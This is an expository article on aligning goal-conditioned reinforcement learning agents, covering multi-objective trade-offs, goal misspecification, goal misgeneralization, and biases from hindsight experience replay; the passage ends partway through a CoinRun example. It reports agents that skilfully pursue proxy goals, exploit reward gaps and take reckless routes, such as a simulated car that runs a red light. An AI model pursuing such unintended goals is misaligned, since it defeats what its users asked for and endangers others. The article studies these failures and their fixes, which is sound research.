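# Aligning goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents with human intentions

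## What goal-conditioned agents are and how they can miss what was intended

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode. An ordinary agent learns one task, but a goal-conditioned agent's policy takes a goal as a second input, so people can ask the same agent for different things. The agent may still do something nobody wanted, for several different reasons.

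### The goal-conditioned form

Consider a small wheeled robot on an office floor of five by five squares, with a printer on one of them. The state s is the square where the robot stands, together with whatever else it senses, and an action a is a move to a neighbouring square. The goal space is the set of goals g that someone may request, here the 25 squares. A goal distribution p(g) fixes how often each goal comes up in training. The reward r_g depends on the goal: 1 when the robot stands on the requested square, 0 otherwise. The policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of each move, given where the robot is and where it ought to go. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

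J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ) ],

where the expectation E runs over goals from p(g) and over the paths that the policy produces for each goal. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and an episode that ends on arrival, a trip of four moves earns about 0.66 and a trip of eight about 0.43, so the robot has reason to take the short way. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) credits the framework to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and by Schaul and colleagues in 2015.

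Because J is an average over p(g), a policy can score well while failing on goals that are rarely requested. If nine requests in ten name a square along the east wall, a policy that gets those right and fails on all the rest still succeeds nine times in ten.

The reward for a goal can take several forms. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) counts a goal as achieved if the agent ends the episode at the goal state or within a small distance of it. All-or-nothing rewards like this provide very little feedback for training, since an untrained agent hardly ever reaches the goal. One remedy is hindsight relabelling, which stores a failed attempt as if its endpoint had been the goal. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a denser reward based on the similarity between an encoding of the state and an encoding of the goal, for instance between a camera image and a sentence. This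 gives the agent feedback at every step, but the similarity between encodings may not match how close a person would judge the agent to be to the goal.

A goal need not describe a whole state. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes in its definition a mapping φ from states to goals. If the robot's state records its position, its battery level and the dirt on its wheels, φ may keep only the position, and the robot then earns its point for reaching the right place even if its wheels are dirty. When goals are sentences, success can also be harder to detect. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where it is impossible to tell from a single moment whether an agent has followed an instruction to shear a sheep for wool. The MineDojo project therefore trained a separate model to compute the reward from the instruction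 and the last several video frames.

### Three meanings of "several goals"

People use the phrase "several goals" for three situations, and what holds in one often fails in another.

An agent may get one goal at a time, such as the printer in one episode and the window in the next. This is what p(g) describes, and the goals compete only for a share of the training.

An agent may also have to satisfy several goals at once. Suppose someone wants the robot to reach the printer soon and to keep off the freshly painted squares on the way. Somebody must then decide how much delay to accept to keep the robot off the paint.

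Finally, an agent may learn a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose that during training, a green mat always happened to lie on the square the trainers requested. A robot that heads for the mat would receive the same reward as one that heads for the requested square. If training produced a robot that heads for the mat, nobody would find out until the mat was on a different square.

### Goals to be satisfied together

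When several goals apply at once, researchers replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one per goal, and compare policies by their expected returns on each goal. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that generally no policy is best on every goal, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among the Pareto-optimal ones.

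The most common rule is a weighted sum, which is convenient because the weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted sums. As *AETDICE* (2026) explains, the problem therefore reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one combined reward, and every standard method applies.

Suppose the robot now serves two desks on each trip and has three policies to choose from. One spends the whole trip at desk A and scores (10, 0), meaning 10 for A and 0 for B. Another spends it at desk B and scores (0, 10). The third divides its time, loses some of it moving between the desks, and scores (4, 4) on every trip. With weight w on desk A and 1 − w on desk B, the three policies are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two values is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced policy. On a graph, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *A Demonstration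 of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the general result that weighted sums cannot find solutions that lie off the convex hull of the Pareto front, meaning those in its concave regions.

This may not be a defect. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose which one desk to serve will average (5, 5), which is better for both desks than the balanced policy's (4, 4). Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise in this way, the achievable averages form a convex shape, with no dents, and weighted sums with positive weights recover every Pareto-optimal policy. Weighted sums can miss some only when policies must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the convexity result among its reasons for using linear weights.

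But the coin-tossing robot leaves one desk with nothing on every trip. This matters if the person cares about each trip rather than the average over many trips. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a criterion for each case: expected scalarised returns (judge each episode, then average the judgements) and scalarised expected returns (average first, then judge the averages). Suppose the judgement is the score of the worse-served desk. The coin-tosser gets 5 if we average first but 0 if we judge each trip, while the balanced policy gets 4 either way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet every one of its episodes is worth zero. Judging each episode is a natural fit for medicine because, as *An Empirical Investigation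 of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out, a patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's.

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. According to *A Practical Guide*, many methods fail when whole episodes are judged by a non-linear rule such as "the worse of the two scores", because that judgement can't be split this way. Applying the rule at each time step makes the value a sum again, but it changes what the agent is rewarded for. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that each step then becomes a separate trade-off, so a robot that serves desk A first and desk B afterwards would score zero throughout, because one desk is getting nothing at any given moment. A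 designer can instead add to the state a record of what each desk has received so far and give the reward at the end of the trip. This works, but it makes the state space larger and the reward less frequent.

A designer can also combine goals with a constraint, such as asking for the highest possible score at desk A provided desk B gets at least 3. Of the three policies, this selects (4, 4). But if the constraint applies only to averages, a robot can serve A on 70% of trips and B on the other 30%, for an average of (7, 3). This satisfies the constraint and beats (4, 4) at desk A, even though the robot again neglects one desk on every trip. The constraint has to hold on each trip to do what the designer presumably meant.

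With a priority ordering, the designer compares policies on the more important goal and uses the other only to break ties. Putting desk A first selects (10, 0). Under a strict ordering, the slightest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. To relax this, the designer can set a threshold, accepting any policy that gives desk A at least 4 and choosing the one among those that gives desk B the most, which is again (4, 4). *A Demonstration of Issues* examines a rule of this type, which discards every action that falls short of a threshold on one objective and takes the fastest of the rest. The threshold is also non-linear, so it causes the same problem with the Bellman equation.

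Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each goal. With equal weights, each extreme policy falls short by 10 on one desk, for a weighted shortfall of 5. The balanced policy falls short by 6 on both, for a weighted shortfall of 3, so it is preferred to either extreme. If only average scores count, the coin-tosser is again the best, with 2.5. Qiu and colleagues also object to weighted sums for a reason that applies even when policies can be randomised. All the mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10) lie on one straight line, so equal weights rate them all the same, and any unequal weights send the robot only to one desk. Moving a weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot straight from one desk to the other. Tchebycheff weights can select each mixture separately.

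In practice, neither the weighted sum nor Tchebycheff scalarization is reliably better. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared them in small discrete environments. Tchebycheff scalarization reached some solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front and did better in one experiment, while the weighted sum did better in another. The study found that such rules often miss many optimal solutions, and that many weight settings led only to solutions already found.

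### From the intended goal to the goal input

A single goal passes through several steps before it becomes behaviour. A person expresses an intended goal as a goal input, such as a square, a code or a sentence. Training shapes how the agent responds to such inputs. On a long task, the agent may then set itself subgoals. Errors can occur at each step, and the remedies differ.

A misspecification is an error in the reward or goal as someone wrote it down. In a goal-conditioned agent, it can occur in the reward function r_g, which a designer writes once, or in the goal input, which a user supplies each time. Murphy illustrates reward misspecification with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its reward depended only on the number of paperclips.

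For goal inputs, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, offer an exact definition. Their setting is planning, with no learning in it: the robot already has a model of what its actions do and computes a list of actions, a plan. A state is the set of facts that hold in it. A goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains them all counts as reaching the goal. Write Gₛ for the stated goal and Gᵢ for the intended one, and T(p, I, D) for the state that results when the robot starts from I and carries out plan p in a world that works according to its model D. The stated goal is misaligned if there exists a plan p such that

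T(p, I, D) ⊇ Gₛ but T(p, I, D) ⊉ Gᵢ.

In words, some plan satisfies what the person said and fails what the person wanted.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a household robot asked for a cup of tea. The user wants good leaves but doesn't say so. The robot looks for the shortest plan, so it takes the nearest leaves, poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, and makes tea that meets the stated goal. The user could also tell the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and brew the tea, but doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. Mechergui and Sreedharan trace misalignment largely to such differences between the robot and what the user believes about it. People leave out what they can't imagine going wrong, such as the fact that tea needs water, so asking "is that all you want?" would not help much. Mechergui and Sreedharan look for better questions, starting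 from the outcome the user's plan would have if the robot were as the user believes.

Whether a goal is misaligned under this definition depends on the robot and its surroundings. Suppose an office robot is told to "be at the printer" when the real wish is for it to be there with clean wheels. If there is wet paint on the floor, the robot could reach the printer by driving through it, so the stated goal is misaligned. If the floor is dry, no such route exists and the same goal is adequate. The definition is also strict, since one bad plan is enough to make a goal misaligned, even if the robot would never choose that plan. A parallel definition for rewards is strict in the same way. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the truly worse one scores higher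 on the proxy. Marklund and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the resulting behaviour is harmful or merely less good than it could be. The objection applies equally to the definition of misaligned goals, which covers both a robot that makes poor tea and one that floods the kitchen.

### From the goal input to the learned behaviour

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its goal input and training reward are both correct. The robot that learned to follow the green mat received its point only on the requested square, so its reward function was correct. The mat is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of such an unintended goal in new situations, despite a correct training reward.

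*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that separates this failure from plain incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Both are failures to generalise, but only the agent following the wrong bot still acted competently. It also did more damage, scoring well below zero, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this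 environment.

Shah and colleagues' definition sets three conditions for the system in the new setting. It must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must not be consistent with that goal but must be consistent with some other goal. A system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can regard it as performing the corresponding task well without any tuning. The definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or to have anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is clearly imprecise. Consistency is also easy to satisfy, since almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal, so for their own examples they require a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the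 best possible.

An earlier definition, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 with experiments on maze and platform-game agents, requires only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and receive low reward. Shah and colleagues added the condition about capabilities because an agent that could not have achieved the intended goal has a different problem. Marklund and colleagues also note that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say how low the reward must be. They suggest using the value that people would have had without the agent as a reference point and counting anything below it as harm. Since this would include a robot knocking over a vase, they add a second, far lower reference point for catastrophe.

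An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal, even when its training contains the information needed to distinguish that goal from the intended one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields, which earned no points. It was trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields worked nearly as well as preferring them only when there were monsters. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, although in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

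The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. The same researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks the user for each value and then answers. Given 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. The examples in the prompt took the place of training, and the proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

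For a goal-conditioned agent there is a compact way to write the failure down. Let M₁ and M₂ measure how fully a run achieves goals g₁ and g₂, for example as success rates. The agent misgeneralizes from g₁ to g₂ if

E[ M₂ | asked for g₁ ] > E[ M₁ | asked for g₁ ],

that is, if it scores higher on goal 2 when someone asks it for goal 1. A robot that reaches the requested square on 10% of trips and the mat on 85% fits the description, and so does an agent that ignores its goal input altogether and always does the same familiar thing. The inequality needs some care. The two measures must be on comparable scales, and goal 2 must not be something that happens anyway: a robot with a dead motor scores excellently on "stay where you are". The agent should therefore do markedly better on goal 2 than on most other goals, and it should have shown that it can pursue goal 1 where the two do not conflict.

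*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in an experiment. The researchers separate "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, from levels where both call for the same behaviour. They check that the agent performs well where the goals coincide, then score its behaviour on the distinguishing levels against the proxy goal, which they never used in training. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the proxy indicate that the agent learned the wrong goal. If both scores are low, the more likely explanation is that the agent cannot handle the level. Somebody must already suspect the proxy in order to score it, so if nobody had noticed the mat, the robot's failures would have looked like poor navigation.

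### From the goal to the subgoals

Some agents break a long task into targets of their own, and these can be wrong even when everything before them was right. The office robot might aim for a nonexistent doorway in the north wall on its way to the printer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies two sources of such mistakes, which are making up an invalid target and misjudging whether a target can be reached. According to the paper, preventing invalid targets reduces goal misgeneralization. Judging feasibility better also reduces it, because the agent can reject a bad target before acting on it. Better judgement reduces capability failures too, because the agent has to understand what it is able to do in order to judge whether a target is within reach. However, a feasibility check does not rule out targets that the robot can reach but should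 not, such as a spot in the middle of the wet paint.

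## Hindsight experience replay: learning goals from accidental outcomes

Hindsight experience replay uses hindsight relabelling to train an agent on its failed attempts as well as its successes. This made many-goal training work on tasks where it had failed completely, but it can also lead an agent to overestimate how reliably it can repeat lucky outcomes and to treat unreachable subgoals as reachable.

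### Why rare rewards stall learning

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n bits. The state is the current row, the goal is another row, and each action flips one bit. Each episode starts with a random state and a random goal, and lasts n steps. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step where the rows differ. A person who knew the rules would flip each bit that differs and finish within n moves.

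An agent has to find this out by trial and error. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and an episode passes through at most 41 of them, so an untrained agent has at best a 1 in 27 billion chance of hitting the goal. Until it does, every action earns the same −1, so the rewards give it no reason to prefer one action to another. Bonuses for visiting new states don't solve this, because the agent already visits new rows all the time and there are too many of them.

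A designer could instead reward the agent for getting closer, for instance by counting the bits that still differ. That works here, but it requires the designer to know what progress looks like. When Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot arm according to the distance between a box and its target, the arm failed at every task they set it. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. They also note that this kind of reward differs from the actual aim, which was to have the box close enough to the target at the end of the episode. An all-or-nothing reward expresses that aim directly, so a method that can learn from it removes one way to misspecify the reward.

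### Replacing the goal after the fact

The method builds on Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a,g) for every state, action and goal. This is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to reach g. After a move from s to s′ that earns reward r, training nudges the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,g),

the reward for the move plus the discounted value of the best next action.

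Suppose someone sends the office robot to the printer and it ends up at the window after four moves. The robot chose those moves with the printer as its goal, apart from a few random ones to explore. The training program stores each move with the goal and the reward, which is 0 for every move. It then copies each record, changes the goal in the copy from "printer" to "window", and recomputes the reward. In the copies, the last move earns 1. The program then draws a random batch from the originals and copies and uses it to update Q. Over many updates, the value of arriving at the window spreads backwards from the last move to the earlier ones.

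The copies are valid training data because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses, but not where a move takes it. A move east leads to the same square whether the robot is looking for the printer or the window. The learning method must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose, because the robot might have moved differently if it had been asked for the window. The program also needs the mapping φ from states to goals, so it can tell which goal a state achieves.

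The simplest choice of replacement goal is the outcome at the end of the episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared this with random states from the same episode, random states from the whole of training, and random states that came later in the episode than the move being relabelled. Later states worked best, with four or eight relabelled copies of each original record. Beyond eight, performance fell because too few of the records still had the goal the agent had been given. The replacement goals also get harder automatically during training, because an untrained agent reaches only easy outcomes and reaches harder ones as it improves.

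On the bit-flipping task, a neural network trained by Q-learning managed rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The simulated arm had to push a box across a table, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. It learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it, although only later-state goals worked well enough for sliding. For lifting, the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table. Training on varied goals was faster than training on a single goal, even when the researchers cared about only one.

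Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact box positions, but the robot had to estimate them from a camera. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all 5 trials. In 2017 they knew of no earlier work in which a robot had learned such complicated behaviour from all-or-nothing rewards alone.

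### Luck recorded as skill

Once relabelled, the record of a lucky accident looks exactly like the record of a skilled move. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) illustrate the consequences by taking any environment with finitely many states and adding one action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently.

Suppose there are 100 states, and an agent trying to reach state 37 makes a jump that has a 1 in 100 chance of landing there. If it lands in state 62 instead, relabelling stores the jump as a successful way to reach 62. The same happens wherever the agent lands, so every relabelled copy of a jump is a success.

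The jump rarely works in the records that keep the original goal, but relabelled copies outnumber those records four to one. If goals are spread evenly over the states, the apparent success rate is (4 + 0.01)/5, or about 80%. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95, the agent values the jump at about 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It values a reliable walk of six moves at 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so it prefers to jump. At the true success rate, the jump is worth less than 0.01, and would be the better choice only if the walk took more than 90 moves.

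Blier and Ollivier prove that the overestimate occurs whenever the agent keeps a separate entry for each combination of state, action and goal, and exploration has some chance of visiting every state and trying every action there. The proof concerns the values at which training settles, which further updates leave unchanged on average. It shows that the jump's value is too high but not by how much, which depends on the share of relabelled records. With one relabelled copy per original, the apparent success rate in the example would be about 50%. Blier and Ollivier also write that the agent will learn to jump every time, which goes further than the theorem. In the example, an agent with a goal five moves away would still walk.

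Their experiments do show the failure in full. In a continuous four-dimensional space with some random noise in every move, agents trained with hindsight replay failed to learn once the jump was added, while ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning succeeded without any relabelling. When they removed the jump and raised the number of dimensions to six, ordinary Q-learning failed because it hardly ever reached a reward. Hindsight replay learned quickly despite the noise, since an agent can correct a small random deviation on its next move, although it can't undo the jump.

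*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the same error as survivorship bias. A robot might have a short route that crosses a risky patch of floor, where it gets stuck three times in four. Relabelling makes the patch itself the goal when the robot gets stuck, and some point on the far side the goal when it gets across, so the relabelled records for the far side contain only successful crossings. In a small grid with a patch like this, hindsight replay taught the robot to take the short route, while ordinary Q-learning taught it to take the long, safe one, which had the higher expected reward.

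This error doesn't occur in a deterministic environment, where the state and action together fix the next state. It arises because the replacement goal carries information about random outcomes. If a move east from a given square always leads to the same neighbour, the robot's later arrival at the window adds no information about where that move led. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay is then unbiased, provided that every state is reachable from every other and that exploration can try every action. With finitely many states, the correct values are the only ones at which training can settle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach those values in practice, but it helps to explain why the method did so well on simulated robot arms, whose physics is deterministic. It doesn't apply to a real office, where slippery floors and people stepping in the way make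 the results of a move uncertain.

### Correcting the estimates

ARCHER (Lanka and Wu, 2018), an early attempt at a correction, changes the rewards. It multiplies the rewards in original records by one constant and those in relabelled records by another, chosen so that the relabelled rewards are higher. With rewards of −1 and 0, for example, it might halve the penalty in the relabelled records. On two simulated tasks, a jointed arm reaching for a target and a finger turning a spinner, this made learning faster, and reversing the constants made it slower. In some experiments, plain hindsight replay caught up later. The change needs no extra computation, but someone has to choose the two constants.

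However, Lanka and Wu were concerned about a different bias. They worried that an agent given the replacement goal would probably have acted differently, so relabelling overstates how likely the recorded actions are. Off-policy learning tolerates this mismatch, and Blier and Ollivier's theorem shows that it causes no bias in a deterministic environment. ARCHER would not help with luck either, because every relabelled jump is a success, and a higher reward for relabelled records would make the jump look even better.

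Blier and Ollivier offer a remedy that does address luck, an algorithm called δ-DQN. It makes two updates for every recorded move from s to s′. One raises the value of the goal that the agent has already achieved by being in s, where luck can play no further part. For the other, the program draws a goal g at random, without regard to what happened, and updates its value from the situation in s′. With a table of values and a learning rate η, the updates are

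q(s,a,φ(s)) ← q(s,a,φ(s)) + η,

q(s,a,g) ← q(s,a,g) + η [γ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′,g) − q(s,a,g)].

The upper line gives credit at every step, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a rare success. The lower line passes value back along the agent's path and subtracts the excess. Once the values are correct, the two lines balance on average. If goals are equally likely, q is Q multiplied by the number of goals, so the ranking of actions for any one goal stays the same. Because g doesn't depend on where the agent landed, a random jump gets no undeserved credit.

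This algorithm, δ-DQN, learned the task with the jump, but it lacked much of what makes hindsight replay useful. Both methods worked on an arm that only had to reach a point. δ-DQN learned nothing on the harder task of pushing a box, which hindsight replay learns easily, and it also failed in the noisy continuous space above 15 dimensions. Blier and Ollivier give two likely reasons. First, a randomly drawn goal usually has little to do with what the agent was doing, so credit spreads slowly and the updates vary widely between samples. Second, a neural network has trouble representing values that are huge close to a goal and tiny everywhere else.

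Schramm and colleagues kept the hindsight goals and changed how much each record counts. Write f(g|s,a) for the chance that g turns up as a hindsight goal after action a in state s, and f(g|s′) for the same chance once the agent is in s′. By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing s′ in the records that carry goal g is

P(s′|s,a) × f(g|s′) / f(g|s,a).

For a jump that lands in state 37, f(37|s′) is 1 and f(37|s,a) is 1/100. The ratio is 100, which turns a true chance of 1 in 100 into certainty. Dividing by the ratio would undo this, except that the hindsight records for goal 37 contain no jumps that landed anywhere else, and no weight can bring back records that aren't there. USHER therefore draws a fraction α of the replacement goals at random from the whole goal space and gives each record the weight

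W = f(g|s,a) / [α f(g|s,a) + (1 − α) f(g|s′)].

With α = 0.1, about 90.1% of the jumps in this mixture hit their goal and 9.9% miss. A hit has a weight of about 0.011 and a miss a weight of 10, so the weighted shares are 0.01 and 0.99, which match the true probabilities. In practice the program has to estimate f, so the weights are only as accurate as that estimate. Schramm and colleagues argue that an earlier correction by Bai and colleagues failed because it assumed that the next state doesn't depend on the goal in the record, which isn't true under hindsight sampling.

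With a weight of 10, a few records can dominate an update. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights, and report the best performance with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3. Limits that tight would leave most of the bias in the jump example, but USHER still learned Blier and Ollivier's task with the jump. This is possibly because it also tracks both the goal the policy was following and the goal used for the reward. In continuous goal spaces, a hindsight goal almost never matches the original goal exactly, so values for which the two goals coincide are correct in the limit even without weights.

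USHER's correction did not reduce performance on the deterministic arm tasks, where it matched hindsight replay. A simulated robot that threw a ball to a chosen spot, with a 50% chance of wind, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% without it. A simulated wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked succeeded close to 100% of the time with USHER and about 50% without it. The physical version succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials with USHER and 4 out of 10 without it, which is too few trials to tell the methods apart, and the robot only played back sequences of moves worked out in simulation. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations per update. Its proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption because the wind was fixed at the start of each attempt, but USHER still did better there.

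These errors are not always alignment problems. One way to tell is to ask what the agent would do if its estimates were right. In another of Schramm and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car learned to run a red light when trained with hindsight replay, and to wait for the light to change when trained with USHER. The reward was the same for both. The first car was trying to reach the requested destination but had misjudged its chances, so its error was a dangerous one of estimation.

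Better estimates would not help an agent whose reward is wrong. Suppose a risky route takes 10 steps and has a 5% chance of a crash, while a safe route takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.95, the risky route is worth 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰, about 0.57, and the safe one is worth 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. A perfectly informed agent would therefore take the risky route. If the person who sent it would not, the reward is misspecified, because the agent is penalized no more for crashing than for failing to arrive. Relabelling repeats such faults because it uses the same reward function for the replacement goals. If that function doesn't penalize driving through wet paint, a drive through the paint to the window is stored as a success.

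### Subgoals that no attempt can reach

Even with luck accounted for, every replacement goal taken from an outcome is one the agent has reached, so the relabelled records contain no examples of goals it can't reach. This does little harm while people choose sensible goals, but some agents use a learned model, called a generator, to propose their own subgoals or predict what will happen next. Generators sometimes produce impossible targets, and an agent that has learned only from successes may judge such a target to be close by and make a plan that depends on reaching it.

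In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied this in a grid world called SwordShieldMonster. The agent has to cross a field of deadly lava squares, pick up a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. If it approaches the monster without both items, the episode ends. The agent can't drop items, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any state in which it doesn't have it. This violates the condition in Blier and Ollivier's theorem that every state be reachable from every other.

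Zhao and colleagues sort targets into three classes according to where the agent is now:

- Reachable targets are states that the agent can get to from its current state under some policy.
- Impossible targets do not exist in the environment at all. The generator may produce a picture with no agent in it, or one with the agent walled in by lava, although the game always leaves a path to success.
- Blocked targets are real states that the agent can no longer reach, or never could from where it started. For an agent that holds the sword, "shield but no sword" is blocked, although an agent with empty hands could still reach it.

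A target may also stand for a set of states, such as "anywhere with both items". Zhao and colleagues prove that unreachable states in the set do not affect its feasibility, so the target is feasible if at least one state in the set is reachable.

They leave the generator as it is and add an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. Write D(s,g) for the number of steps from state s to target g under the agent's current policy. After each move from s to s′, the rule is

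D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g),

where D(s′,g) is 0 if s′ meets the target and infinite if the episode has ended without meeting it. For a target three steps away, the estimate settles at 3. For an impossible target, no state ever supplies the 0, so every update adds a step and the estimate keeps climbing. Nobody has to label a target as impossible. The program only needs a test for whether a given state meets a given target.

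The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a maximum, which was 16 in the experiments. Adding the probabilities for 1 to τ steps gives the chance of reaching the target within τ steps. Any target that takes at least the maximum number of steps falls into the last bin, so the evaluator can't distinguish a remote target from one that doesn't exist. Its estimates also depend on the agent's current policy, so a half-trained agent may reject a target that it could reach after more training.

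The rule corrects the estimate for an impossible target only if training includes that target, and the usual relabelling never does. If all replacement goals come from later in the same episode, the evaluator is never trained on states that the agent has left and cannot return to. Drawing goals from anywhere in the episode includes some of these states, but a short episode covers only a small part of the world. Zhao and colleagues add two further sources of replacement goals. "Generate" attaches a newly generated target to a recorded move, so the evaluator trains on the same kind of targets that it will have to evaluate. "Pertask" attaches a state from another episode of the same task. If the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, this can pair a state with only the sword with a target that has only the shield. Repeated updates then train the evaluator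 to treat that target as unreachable from that state.

"Generate" requires running the generator during training, and both strategies take training time away from nearby, reachable targets, which matter most for planning. In most experiments, half of the replacement goals came from the same episode and a quarter from each of the two added strategies.

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to Skipper, an existing agent that generates candidate states, connects them in a graph and plans a path through it. They trained Skipper on 50 layouts of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps and tested it on new layouts, some with less lava and some with more. About 3% of the generated targets were impossible and about 5% were blocked. On average across 20 training runs, the evaluator made the distance estimates for both kinds considerably more accurate. Skipper also chose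 these targets significantly less often and completed more of the new layouts.

They found a similar fall in LEAP, an agent that plans a whole sequence of subgoals and can fail if one of them is impossible. They tested it in a second grid world whose main difficulty was impossible targets. With the evaluator, LEAP included significantly fewer of these targets in its plans and performed better on new layouts. A third agent, Dyna, updates its values using imagined next states, so an impossible state can corrupt what it learns. When the evaluator rejected imagined states that the agent could not reach in one step, Dyna's values became more accurate and its performance improved.

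The researchers could make these measurements because the worlds were small enough to compute which targets were reachable. Nobody would have such a list for a physical robot, so it would be much harder to count how often the robot plans toward unreachable targets. Rejecting a target also leaves the agent temporarily without a plan. It can then get another target from the generator or explore at random, but random exploration has risks on a real robot.

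Zhao and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as one kind of delusional behaviour, but the cases they measured are mostly closer to estimation errors. Skipper's task was still to defeat the monster, and it misjudged how to get there. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires behaviour that does well by some other goal, and no agent does well at reaching a state that doesn't exist. The evaluator improved the agent's behaviour through better distance estimates alone, with no new reward or instruction, so the most likely explanation for much of the trouble is that the agent had misjudged what it could reach.

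## Maze and platform-game agents that learned a second goal

An agent can judge its chances of success well and still skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) present the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first demonstrations of this in neural-network agents. Their agents received no goal as input. Each was trained on a single task with a correct reward but learned a proxy goal.

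The researchers used Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only screen pixels. They trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as well as it had before.

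An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed it slightly less often than this. They separately counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck, which they treated as failures of capability.

Training new agents with the coin in a random place in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. Out of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 in which an agent could run to the end and earn nothing, so going for the coin now earned more reward than running to the wall.

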